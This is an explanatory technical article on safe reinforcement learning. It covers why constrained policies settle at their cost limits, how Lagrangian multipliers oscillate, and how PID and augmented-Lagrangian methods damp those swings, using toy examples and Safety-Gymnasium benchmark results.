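# Optimization pathologies near safety constraint boundaries in learned policies

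## Cost limits, safe sets and the two kinds of boundary

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. Engineers who train robots or vehicles this way usually also want the system to do little or no damage, and the branch of the field called safe reinforcement learning expresses this as a limit on unsafe behaviour. Since exceeding the limit usually earns more reward, training tends to push the system to the limit and keep it there. The penalty for unsafe behaviour may then oscillate without settling, the controller may switch between two actions many times a second, or a small error in measuring safety may determine whether the limit holds at all. The phrase "optimization pathologies near safety constraint boundaries" covers these failures. They are easy to confuse,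 partly because "boundary" has two meanings in this literature.

### Policies, costs and the cost limit

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It maps each state, such as a robot's position and speed, to a probability distribution over actions. In current work, the policy is nearly always a neural network whose weights are adjusted during training. At every step, the environment returns a reward and a separate cost, which counts unsafe events or unsafe time. For example, the cost might be 1 for each step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise.

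The standard way to combine the two is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book and which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought to neural-network policies. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The cost limit is d, and a policy's slack is d − J_C(π), which is negative when the policy breaks the limit. The constraint is active if the best permitted policy has zero slack. Some constraints never become active. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found two tasks in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, where even an algorithm that ignored cost finished within the limit at the easiest setting.

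Theory usually discounts later steps by a factor γ slightly below 1, while benchmarks mostly report the plain total over an episode, which is easier to read. Either way, the limit d applies to an average over episodes, so a policy can meet it without any single episode coming near d. Suppose a robot can run an errand fast, for reward 10 and cost 50, or slowly, for reward 4 and cost 0, and the limit is 25. The best permitted policy chooses each option with probability 1/2. Its average reward is 7 and its average cost is exactly 25, although no single episode costs 25. Altman showed more generally that the best policy under cost limits may have to randomise, a result summarised in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026).

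In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for limiting a separate cost rather than subtracting a penalty from the reward for unsafe behaviour, because nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. A penalty that is too small gives an unsafe policy, and one that is too large may give a policy that learns nothing, whereas a limit states the requirement directly. They also address the objection that a badly designed cost function is as dangerous as a badly designed reward, and that constraints therefore only move the problem around. They reply that people can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn rewards, and they conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from one task to the next better than a reward would. The objection still seems to apply, at least in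 part, since a limit can only restrain what the cost function counts.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Most algorithms do put a penalty back, but they let training find its size. The device is the Lagrangian, a single objective that folds the constraint into the reward:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

When the multiplier λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. λ is an exchange rate between cost and reward. At λ = 0.5, one unit of cost cancels half a unit of reward. Kushwaha and colleagues call λ the "price" of violating the constraint.

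The right price depends on the task, so the usual method adjusts it during training. After each round the algorithm measures the policy's cost and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. Cost above the limit raises the price and slack lowers it. The price never drops below zero, because a negative price would pay the policy for being unsafe. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the theory behind this scheme needs the policy to learn on a much faster timescale than the multiplier, so that each new price meets a policy that has already adapted to the old one.

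The errand robot shows a limitation of using a multiplier λ to enforce a cost limit. At λ = 0.12, the fast run is worth 10 − 0.12 × 50 = 4, the same as the slow run. Below 0.12 the robot should always run fast, and above it always slowly, so its cost jumps from 50 to 0 as λ crosses 0.12. The coin flip, with an expected cost of 25, is among the best policies at λ = 0.12, but so is every other mix of the two runs, so setting λ cannot single it out.

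### Two boundaries

The cost limit d sets a boundary in the space of policies between those with expected cost below d and those with expected cost above it. A policy is at the boundary when its expected cost equals d. Because expected cost is an average over many episodes, the robot's state at a single moment doesn't show where this boundary is.

The other boundary lies in the state space. It is set by requirements that must hold at every step, such as that the torque on a joint stays below its maximum, a car keeps its distance, or a drone stays inside its altitude corridor. Kushwaha and colleagues call these instantaneous constraints and observe that they are hard to satisfy through learning alone, so engineers often enforce them with an outside mechanism such as a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with a nearby safe one.

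In control theory, the safe set contains the states from which some choice of actions keeps the system within its constraints from then on. It is usually smaller than the set of states where no constraint has been violated yet. For example, a car heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs v²/2a = 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. Five metres from the wall, it has not hit anything and its cost is still zero, but it is already outside the safe set because no action can prevent a collision. The edge of the safe set is therefore a curve relating distance to speed, and it coincides with the wall only when the car is barely moving. If the constraint is a speed limit and a robot can slow down at once, the edge of the safe set is the speed limit itself.

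A robot can be at one boundary and far from the other. For example, a four-legged robot might have a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second, a cost of 1 for every step above it, episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. One policy walks at 1 metre per second for 975 steps and runs at 4 for the remaining 25. Its expected cost is 25, so it is on the boundary in policy space, even though its state is far from the speed limit for almost the whole episode. A second policy runs at 2.61 metres per second on every step. Its state is always close to the edge of the safe set, but its cost is zero, which is 25 below the cost limit.

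Reported costs cannot distinguish between these cases. On the *CRAX* version of this task, Tomilin and colleagues found that one algorithm used most of its cost budget while another settled at an average cost of 0.4. The second was clearly far from the limit in policy space, but its total cost doesn't show whether the robot's states were just under the speed limit or well below it.

The two formulations coincide when the cost limit d is zero and costs are never negative. Expected cost can then be zero only if unsafe steps have probability zero, so the averaged limit becomes a rule about every state the policy reaches. The boundaries still differ, because every compliant policy has zero slack in the cost limit, even one that keeps its robot parked in the middle of an empty room, far from the edge of the safe set.

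### Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the experimental evidence comes from *Safety-Gymnasium*, a family of simulated tasks. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built it as a successor to Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released at OpenAI, and published it with implementations of 16 safe-learning algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues describe Safety-Gymnasium as the most widely used benchmark for safe learning in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces.

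Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks put a robot in an arena with things to reach and things to avoid. In the task described on its *Goal* page, the robot earns reward for each bit of progress towards a target and a bonus for reaching it, after which the target moves. Level 1 has eight hazards, patches of floor that incur cost when the robot enters them. The episode ends after 1,000 steps. In other tasks, the robot pushes a box, presses buttons, or circles a point between two walls that it must not cross. According to Ji and colleagues, the best path in the circling task follows the walls, so a well-trained robot spends much of the episode at the edge in state space.

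The velocity tasks use standard simulated walkers and runners and assign a cost of 1 to each step above a speed threshold. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, each threshold is half the top speed that an unconstrained learner reached after a million steps of training. The threshold is 2.62 for the four-legged Ant and 0.74 for the one-legged Hopper. Setting thresholds this way also creates a conflict in the task, because the fastest policy is certain to exceed the threshold.

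Ji and colleagues ran their algorithms with a cost limit of 25 per episode, and many later papers have used the same limit. In a velocity task, it allows a robot to exceed the speed limit 2.5 per cent of the time. The cost limit is harder to interpret in other tasks, such as one in *CRAX* where the cost increases the further a humanoid rises above a low ceiling, so a limit of 25 could allow many slight excesses or a few large ones. Spoor and colleagues complain that researchers often choose the limit arbitrarily. They tested navigation tasks at 10 and 25, and velocity tasks at 25 and 400, and found that the ranking of methods depended on the limit.

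Two algorithms are very common. PPO-Lagrangian uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular learning method that keeps each update small, to maximize reward minus λ times cost, while adjusting λ as above. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead limits each update to policies that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within d, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

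CPO comes with a guarantee, though a weaker one than its name suggests. Achiam and colleagues proved that the expected cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, and ε measures how far, in the worst state, the new policy's choice of action shifts expected future cost. With the settings that Ji and colleagues used, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound works out at d + 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out once ε passes about 0.07. In practice the algorithm also only approximates the update to which the theorem applies.

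Results for plain PPO, which ignores cost, give an idea of how much reward is lost by enforcing the limit. On the Ant velocity task, Ji and colleagues recorded a reward of about 5,900 for plain PPO and a cost of 944, meaning it was speeding for roughly 94 per cent of the episode. PPO-Lagrangian earned about 3,200 at a cost of 5. On the level 1 Goal navigation task with Point, the simplest of the robots, PPO-Lagrangian finished at a cost of 38 and CPO at 27, both above the limit of 25. When Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the same task, using another code library and 35 million steps, its cost averaged 25.5 over the last stretch of training. Any single figure should be treated with caution, given such a large gap between two runs of nominally the same method. Tomilin and colleagues also found wide 95 per cent confidence intervals, which reached about 40 per cent either side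 of the mean with three training runs per method and still 22 per cent with five.

### A problem small enough to solve by hand

Neural networks hide most of the mechanics, so it helps to have a case with one number in it. Let x stand for how hard a robot drives itself, let x also be its cost, and let its reward be

R(x) = 10x − x², subject to x ≤ 3

Without the limit, the reward 10x − x² peaks at 25 when x = 5, where its slope, 10 − 2x, is zero. With the limit x ≤ 3, the best choice is x = 3, where the reward is 21. The reward is still rising there, which is usually why a best permitted policy sits at its limit. For a given λ, the Lagrangian 10x − x² − λ(x − 3) is largest at x = 5 − λ/2, so the multiplier that brings x to 3 is λ = 4. This equals the slope of the reward at the limit.

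| Multiplier λ | Chosen x | Reward | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 16 | 1 |

If the limit had been 6, the robot would have stopped at 5 anyway, and the correct multiplier would have been 0. Unlike the errand robot's, this robot's best choice changes smoothly with the multiplier, and at λ = 4 there is only one best choice. The toy example has no states, only a policy with a single adjustable number, so its only boundary is the one in policy space.

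### Five things that happen at a boundary

- Boundary-hugging means staying at or very near a limit because reward is higher there, and it can be perfectly steady.
- Oscillation happens over the course of training, when the multiplier and the policy's cost keep swinging above and below their target values instead of settling.
- Gradient blow-up is the growth of the training signal without bound as slack shrinks to zero, as happens when the objective contains the logarithm of the slack.
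- Chattering takes place while the system is running, when the applied action switches rapidly back and forth near a constraint boundary.
- Threshold exploitation means meeting the measured limit while defeating the purpose for which people set it.

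## Why the best policy sits at its cost limit

The one-number robot did best at x = 3, the highest value its limit allows, and the errand robot's best policy used its whole allowance of 25. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the normal case. Its theorem covers constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards and costs. If at least one policy meets the cost limit, and every policy that earns the highest possible reward exceeds it, then every best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly d.

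### The proof by mixing

The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected reward is then the weighted sum J_R = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), and expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Averaging two occupancy measures therefore averages their expected rewards and costs. Some policy always produces this average. For example, an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode and follow one of the two policies to the end. A policy that depends only on the current state can produce the same measure by choosing actions with the right frequencies.

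The rest is an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some best permitted policy π* has a cost below d.
2. Let π_r be a policy with the highest reward of all. By the second premise its cost is above d. Its reward must also be strictly higher than that of π*, since otherwise π* would be a reward-maximising policy that meets the limit, and the premise rules those out.
3. Mix the two, with weight w on π_r and 1 − w on π*. The reward is (1 − w) J_R(π*) + w J_R(π_r), which is more than J_R(π*) for any w above zero.
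4. The cost is (1 − w) J_C(π*) + w J_C(π_r). It stays within d as long as w is at most (d − J_C(π*)) / (J_C(π_r) − J_C(π*)), which is a positive number.
5. So a permitted policy exists that earns more than π*, and π* was not the best after all.

(The main text of the paper has a misprint at step 3, with J_c in the first term where J_r is meant. The appendix has it right.)

For the errand robot, π* would be the slow run and π_r the fast one. The largest permitted weight on the fast run is (25 − 0) / (50 − 0) = 1/2, which is the coin flip. The theorem concerns only the boundary in policy space.

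### The shadow price

Let R*(d) be the highest reward that any policy can earn under a cost limit of d. Its graph is called the return-cost frontier, where "return" means total reward. For the one-number robot, R*(d) = 10d − d² for limits up to 5, and 25 for higher limits. The slope up to 5 is 10 − 2d, so at a limit of 3, raising the limit slightly increases the highest reward at a rate of 4 per unit of cost. This rate is the shadow price, and it equals the multiplier λ = 4 that brought the robot to its limit.

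The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives the equality in a few lines. Write C(x) for the cost, and let the limit move slightly. The best point x* moves with it and keeps zero slack, so C(x*) = d, and differentiating gives C′(x*) · dx*/dd = 1. At the best point the Lagrangian is flat, so R′(x*) = λ C′(x*). The chain rule then gives

dR*/dd = R′(x*) · dx*/dd = λ C′(x*) · dx*/dd = λ

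The shadow price accurately estimates the change in reward only for small changes in the limit. Raising the robot's limit from 3 to 3.1 adds 0.39 units of reward, close to the estimated 0.4. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds 4 units instead of the estimated 8, and raising it beyond 5 adds nothing more. At a limit of exactly 5, the best policy has zero slack, but the shadow price is also zero because the same policy would be best without a limit.

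The same relation holds for constrained Markov decision processes under standard regularity conditions. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies it to a system that answers questions by searching a database of facts, with limits on edits, search steps and tokens. Its multiplier on tokens is the accuracy that one more permitted token would add.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) reports an experiment that tests whether a constraint's multiplier reflects how much the constraint reduces reward. An agent had to cross a map with five obstacles and avoid each with probability 0.999, and each obstacle had its own multiplier. The final multipliers ranged from 1.128, for a round obstacle that was easy to skirt, to 2.835, for a rectangular one near the goal. When the agent was retrained with one obstacle removed at a time, reward rose most without the rectangular obstacle and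 least without the round one. Removing an obstacle is a large change, so the results support the ranking of the multipliers more than their size.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) used the mixing argument to show that the frontier is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the limit loosens. If one policy is best at a limit of 10 and another at 30, an even mix of them has a cost of at most 20 and a reward equal to the average of theirs, so R*(20) can't be lower than that average.

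Concavity also makes the boundary theorem quantitative. A policy with slack s can earn at most R*(d) − λs, where λ is the shadow price at d. For the errand robot, λ is 0.12, so leaving all 25 units unused reduces the reward by at least 3 units, and the slow run does earn 4 instead of 7. A nearly optimal policy must therefore be close to the limit when λ is high, but it can leave much of its allowance unused when λ is low.

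### When the premises fail

If some reward-maximising policy stays within the cost limit, nothing pushes training towards that limit. This is true of the one-number robot with a limit of 6 and of the two *CRAX* tasks mentioned earlier.

The theorem is also about the best of all policies, whereas training searches only those that a particular network can represent. If the errand robot cannot randomise, the slow run is its only permitted option, so its best permitted policy has a slack of 25. Fan and colleagues therefore extend the result only to networks that can attain the true constrained optimum. How much this matters in practice depends on how flexible the network is. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* shows that if the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within ε in every state, the optimum found through the Lagrangian falls short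 by at most (B + λ) ε / (1 − γ), where B is the largest reward for one step and λ is the multiplier of a slightly tighter problem. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is B + λ, against a possible total reward of 100B, so the loss is small unless the multiplier is very large.

An optimiser can also stop before it reaches the best policy. In the obstacle experiment, training settled on policies that were safer than the required level of 0.999. The researchers attributed this to updating the policy and the multipliers together, which takes less computation than solving for the best policy for each setting of the multipliers but is not guaranteed to end on the boundary.

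Lagrangian methods have another difficulty, seen earlier with the errand robot. At the right multiplier, the coin flip is only one of many equally good policies. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns to do this. To solve this, they give the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after training. The agent then switches between policies as the multiplier changes, and they prove that its long-run averages meet the requirements even if none of the individual policies does.

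### Converting slack into reward

Since training can stop short of the limit, Fan and colleagues also worked out what a policy with slack could gain from one small step. Let g_R and g_C be the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, the directions in which changing the network's weights raises each of them fastest. A step along g_C that uses up a fraction β of the slack changes the reward by about

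β × slack × (g_R · g_C) / |g_C|²

This is a gain only if g_R · g_C is positive, meaning the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart. The slack must also be small enough that curvature doesn't cancel the gain. For the one-number robot at x = 2, the slack is 1, the reward slope is 6 and the cost slope is 1. At those slopes, using half the slack should add 3 units of reward, but it adds 2.75 because the reward slope falls as x increases.

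The condition on the gradients can easily fail early in training. A robot that still steers badly might earn more reward and hit fewer things by steering better. The reward and cost gradients then point in opposing directions, and a step taken to raise cost would also lower reward.

Their algorithm, boundary-seeking policy gradient, includes a pull towards the limit in every update. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the direction of the update is

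[g_R − ((g_R · g_C) / |g_C|²) g_C] − η (J_C − d) g_C / |g_C|

The bracketed term is the reward gradient without its component along the cost gradient. Moving in that direction raises reward and, to first order, leaves cost unchanged. The last term, with strength η, lowers cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under.

Collecting the terms in g_C turns this into an ordinary Lagrangian step, g_R − λ g_C, with

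λ = (g_R · g_C) / |g_C|² + η (J_C − d) / |g_C|

So the algorithm has no separate multiplier to learn, but its λ can be negative, unlike the usual multiplier, which stops at zero. Fan and colleagues prove that with exact gradients, shrinking step sizes and a cost gradient that never vanishes, the policy's cost converges to d from either side. This is useful if the limit is active, but can make the policy worse if it isn't. For the one-number robot with a limit of 6, the reward peaks at 25 when x = 5, but the method keeps moving x towards 6, where the reward is 24 and the cost is higher. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees an optimum on the boundary only under the extra assumption that the end point is locally optimal among permitted policies.

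The convergence proof doesn't cover the version that Fan and colleagues tested, which runs on PPO with estimated gradients and an estimated distance to the limit. On the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, this version earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and kept its cost near the limit, while the other two settled well inside it. CRPO takes steps to improve reward while the limit holds and steps to reduce cost when it doesn't. ESPO chooses its steps according to how far the reward and cost gradients agree. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that one task cannot establish a general ranking. Neither CRPO nor ESPO is a Lagrangian method, and PPO-Lagrangian also finished close to the limit on this task in runs by Spoor and colleagues, so an explicit pull towards the boundary doesn't seem necessary for getting there.

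### Frontiers from 2,480 training runs

Those runs are the broadest evidence on where trained policies end up. Spoor and colleagues took eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four with a speed threshold. On each they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and then with three ways of choosing the multiplier at each of two cost limits. With ten random seeds per setting, this makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs. They averaged reward and cost over the last 5 per cent of training, so that each fixed multiplier gave one point and the 25 points together traced an estimated frontier. (They also rescaled the gradients so that λ = 1 gives reward and cost equal pull. The shadow price in units of reward is therefore the slope of the frontier and not the multiplier itself.)

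The frontier's slope varies greatly between tasks and within them. In the circling task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. In the button-pressing task, the slope hardly changes. For the one-legged Hopper, the frontier is steep below 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300. A limit of 25 is therefore severe in some tasks and mild in others. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits from both steep and flat regions, such as 15 and 40 for the Goal task.

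If the true frontier is concave, it cannot include the second steep stretch in Hopper's measured curve. The proof of concavity uses discounted totals and the best possible policies, while the measured curve shows undiscounted totals for the policies PPO found, smoothed over noisy runs. The steep stretch therefore probably reflects the learning algorithm more than the task. A preliminary comparison on the circling task supports this, since a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, produced a differently shaped frontier with a worse trade-off.

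The table shows the results for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier during training.

| Task | Cost at lower limit | Reward | Cost at higher limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 (limit 10) | 42.4 | 19.9 (limit 25) | 41.8 |
| Goal | 9.1 (limit 10) | 6.6 | 25.5 (limit 25) | 22.8 |
| Button | 7.8 (limit 10) | 0.5 | 26.7 (limit 25) | 5.6 |
| Push | 8.9 (limit 10) | 0.6 | 25.4 (limit 25) | 4.4 |
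| Hopper | 24.5 (limit 25) | 1,683 | 357.8 (limit 400) | 1,683 |
| Walker2d | 22.6 (limit 25) | 3,128 | 381.7 (limit 400) | 3,400 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.3 (limit 25) | 2,746 | 315.4 (limit 400) | 2,940 |
| Ant | 27.8 (limit 25) | 3,387 | 323.5 (limit 400) | 2,727 |

Mean cost followed the limit in every task. It ranged from 7.8 to 9.6 with a limit of 10, from 19.9 to 27.8 with a limit of 25, and from 315 to 382 with a limit of 400. With the limit of 25, mean cost exceeded the limit in four of the eight tasks. Individual runs varied more than these means, especially with the limit of 400.

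Reward tracked the limit much less closely than cost did. In the Goal task, loosening the limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled reward, adding about one unit of reward per unit of cost. Hopper's cost rose more than fourteenfold with no increase in reward. Although these policies were close to their limits, they were not close to optimal. Ant earned less under the looser limit, which could not happen if both of its policies were the best permitted, since any policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 400.

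The boundary theorem is only part of the explanation. The multiplier update also contributes, because the multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero. As long as a lower multiplier leads to higher cost, the update moves both mediocre and good policies to the limit.

Results with fixed multipliers support that reading. For each task and limit, Spoor and colleagues trained with the multiplier at which their estimated cost curve crossed the limit. With a limit of 25, the cost was 4.75 on the circling task and below 7 on all four velocity tasks. They attribute such deviations to the smoothing of the curves they used to choose the multiplier.

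Another possible cause is a jump like the errand robot's at λ = 0.12. The HalfCheetah runs with a fixed multiplier and a limit of 400 look like an example. Their mean cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428. Since costs cannot be negative, some runs must have ended far above the mean and many far below it.

On the circling task, at least, using more of the cost allowance added little reward. The policies with a cost of 4.75 earned a reward of 45.2, while the best method that met the limit earned 46.1 at a cost of 23.4. The difference is about 0.05 units of reward per additional unit of cost.

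The 46.1 came from the third way of setting the multiplier, a PID controller. A full PID controller responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. With a cost limit of 25, its mean costs across the eight tasks ranged from 16.8 to 30.8, a wider spread than with the simpler update. But Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with the rate-of-change term switched off, so the comparison shows little about how well a tuned PID controller can perform.

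### A ceiling or an allowance

The stated objective and the way it is optimized are thus enough to bring a policy's cost close to the limit, without any intent to exploit it. PPO-Lagrangian uses the cost limit d only to update the multiplier, and the policy network never receives d as an input. A cost close to d is therefore not enough evidence that an agent exploits thresholds.

A designer who sets a cost limit of 25 may accept that much cost if the task requires it, but still much prefer a cost of 3. The constrained problem cannot express this preference, because it treats all policies within the limit as equally safe and ranks them by reward alone. Ray and colleagues defended this treatment by arguing that safety requirements saturate, meaning that once a system meets the threshold, further caution makes it no safer. This is plausible for a speed limit with a generous margin built in,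 but much less plausible when the cost is a count of collisions. Fan and colleagues depart further than most from the designer's preference, since their main measure of success is the absolute distance between cost and limit, which gives costs of 20 and 30 the same score.

The designer could add her preference for slack to the objective by subtracting a penalty p for each unit of cost, while keeping the limit. For the one-number robot, the reward becomes 10x − x² − px, which peaks at x = 5 − p/2. With p = 2 the peak is at 4, so the robot still goes to its limit of 3. Only a penalty above 4, the shadow price, moves it below the limit. To get slack this way, the designer has to know roughly what the shadow price is, but she chose a limit so that she wouldn't have to search for the right penalty.

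## Oscillation of a learned penalty around the limit

The multiplier update pulls a policy's cost towards the limit d but often fails to hold it there. Cost rises above d, the multiplier climbs and pushes cost well below d, the multiplier falls again, and the cycle repeats. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports either this cycle or a large overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym environments it tested. Language models trained under a cost limit show at least the start of the cycle. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rose while the model's cost exceeded the limit and fell once the cost no longer did. That run lasted only 20 steps, too few to show whether the cycle would have repeated.

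### The exact response is a switch

Suppose the policy is frozen at cost c, and λ can take any value from 0 to some maximum λ_max. The multiplier's side of the problem is to minimise the Lagrangian, and the only part that depends on λ is λ(d − c). Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write out the solution:

- λ = 0 if c < d
- any λ from 0 to λ_max if c = d
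- λ = λ_max if c > d

They call this a bang-bang response, after the control engineering term for a controller that is always fully on or fully off. It occurs even when the algorithm has the exact cost.

The one-number robot, with reward 10x − x² and a limit of 3, oscillates if the policy and multiplier take turns fully optimizing against each other's current value. With λ_max = 10 and λ starting at 0, the robot chooses x = 5, which is over the limit, so λ jumps to 10. The robot then chooses x = 0, which is under the limit, so λ drops back to 0. The reward alternates between 25 and 0 forever, and x and λ never reach their correct values of 3 and 4.

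### Why the gradual update overshoots

Practical algorithms avoid the jump by changing λ a little at a time, in proportion to J_C − d. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is then a running total of past excesses minus past slack. Stooke and colleagues point out that this is integral control. Its well-known weakness is that the total keeps growing while cost is above the limit, so λ peaks just when cost gets back to the limit and no longer needs to be reduced.

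To see this in the toy problem, let x follow the slope of the Lagrangian while λ follows the excess:

x′ = 10 − 2x − λ

λ′ = β (x − 3)

Here β is the multiplier's learning rate, measured against the policy's. Write u = x − 3 for the deviation from the limit. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

u″ + 2u′ + βu = 0

This is the equation for a weight on a spring with friction. Its solutions behave like eˢᵗ with s = −1 ± √(1 − β), so x oscillates whenever β is greater than 1.

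Suppose β = 9 and the robot starts at its unconstrained best, x = 5, with λ = 0. When x first falls to 3, λ has reached 7.05, far above the correct value of 4. So x keeps falling to 2.34, then rises to 3.22, and each swing is about a third the size of the one before. At β = 0.1, x doesn't oscillate, but its excess over the limit eventually takes about 13.5 units of time to halve, and the robot is over the limit throughout. This prolonged violation is the drawback of the slow multiplier that the convergence theory requires.

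Stooke and colleagues varied the learning rate on a task in which a four-legged robot walks to a goal with a cost limit of 50. Higher rates made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. This is consistent with the equation, because an untrained policy often starts with a low cost that then climbs. A toy robot that starts at x = 3 with λ = 0 overshoots by 0.86 at β = 9 and by only 0.35 at β = 100, although one that starts at x = 5 undershoots more when β is larger.

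High rates also reduced the reward. On a button-pressing task, the highest rate made the multiplier swing from one extreme to the other, much like the bang-bang response, and Stooke and colleagues attribute the lost reward to these swings.

### Rewards without curvature

The friction in the toy equation comes from the curvature of the reward, whose slope falls by 2 for every unit of x. If the reward were a straight line, say 4x, the first equation would be x′ = 4 − λ, and the deviation would obey

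u″ + βu = 0

These swings never die down. If an algorithm updates x and λ simultaneously in finite steps, they even grow.

Linear rewards are less artificial than they look, because expected reward and expected cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, as the mixing proof used. For example, if the errand robot runs fast with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is 50p. Under gradient updates, p and λ circle their correct values of 1/2 and 0.12 without getting closer.

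The weights of a neural network affect the occupancy measure nonlinearly, so real training has curvature, which can be positive or negative. Stooke and colleagues quote a 1988 result by Platt and Barr for the general case with an equality constraint. In that result, the damping is the curvature of the negative reward plus λ times the curvature of the cost, and the system converges if the damping is positive in every direction.

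Some methods use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this amplifies the oscillation because the network generalises. A correction meant for one state can therefore shift the multipliers of others.

### A safe average and an unsafe final policy

Suppose the errand robot's p swings between 0.1 and 0.9 and averages 1/2 over a full cycle. The average cost then equals the limit of 25, but the final policy's cost could be anywhere from 5 to 45, depending on when training stops.

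The standard convergence guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to the average of the policies saved during training, meaning a mixture policy that picks one of them at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy and that the one picked may break the limit badly. In practice, people deploy the final policy, which the guarantees don't cover.

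A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy itself. It states that the policy's reward is within some ε of the best permitted reward and that its cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. To prove one, researchers have to supply the missing curvature. Earlier work added a bonus for randomness in the policy and a squared penalty on the multiplier. Lu and colleagues instead use the augmented Lagrangian, a classical method that adds a squared penalty on the constraint. With w as the weight of the penalty and a term that doesn't depend on the policy left out, the policy maximises

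J_R(π) − (w/2) · max(0, J_C(π) − d + λ/w)²

For the errand robot at λ = 0.12, this objective has a single peak at p = 1/2, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian is flat.

Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy is within ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², provided each round solves its optimisation problem accurately enough. For policies stored as tables, and for a simple parametric family, the total number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64. The theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, but they report that a neural version performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A large w also makes the problem ill-conditioned, which the next section discusses.

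### Adding a proportional term

Another way to add friction is to let the multiplier respond to the current excess as well as the accumulated one. In the toy problem, adding K(x − 3) to λ gives

u″ + (2 + K)u′ + βu = 0

The oscillation disappears once (2 + K)² reaches 4β, which happens at K = 4 when β = 9. Starting from x = 5 with nothing accumulated, the robot now dips about 0.01 below the limit, compared with 0.66 before. Raising K further slows the final decay of the deviation, from a rate of 3 per unit of time at K = 4 to 0.46 at K = 18. With the straight-line reward, K provides all the damping, and the oscillation stops at K = 6.

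Stooke and colleagues proposed the full PID controller, whose rate-of-change term responds to rising cost before it reaches the limit. It sets

λ = max(0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D D)

where I is the running total of J_C − d, floored at zero, and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. They compared it with integral control alone, using the same PPO-based learner in Safety Gym. On the button-pressing task, a proportional gain of 1 damped the swings at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 while reward stayed high. In all four environments where they varied K_I, the proportional term lowered the total excess cost over training for every K_I below 0.1. They show these results as curves and don't give an overall percentage.

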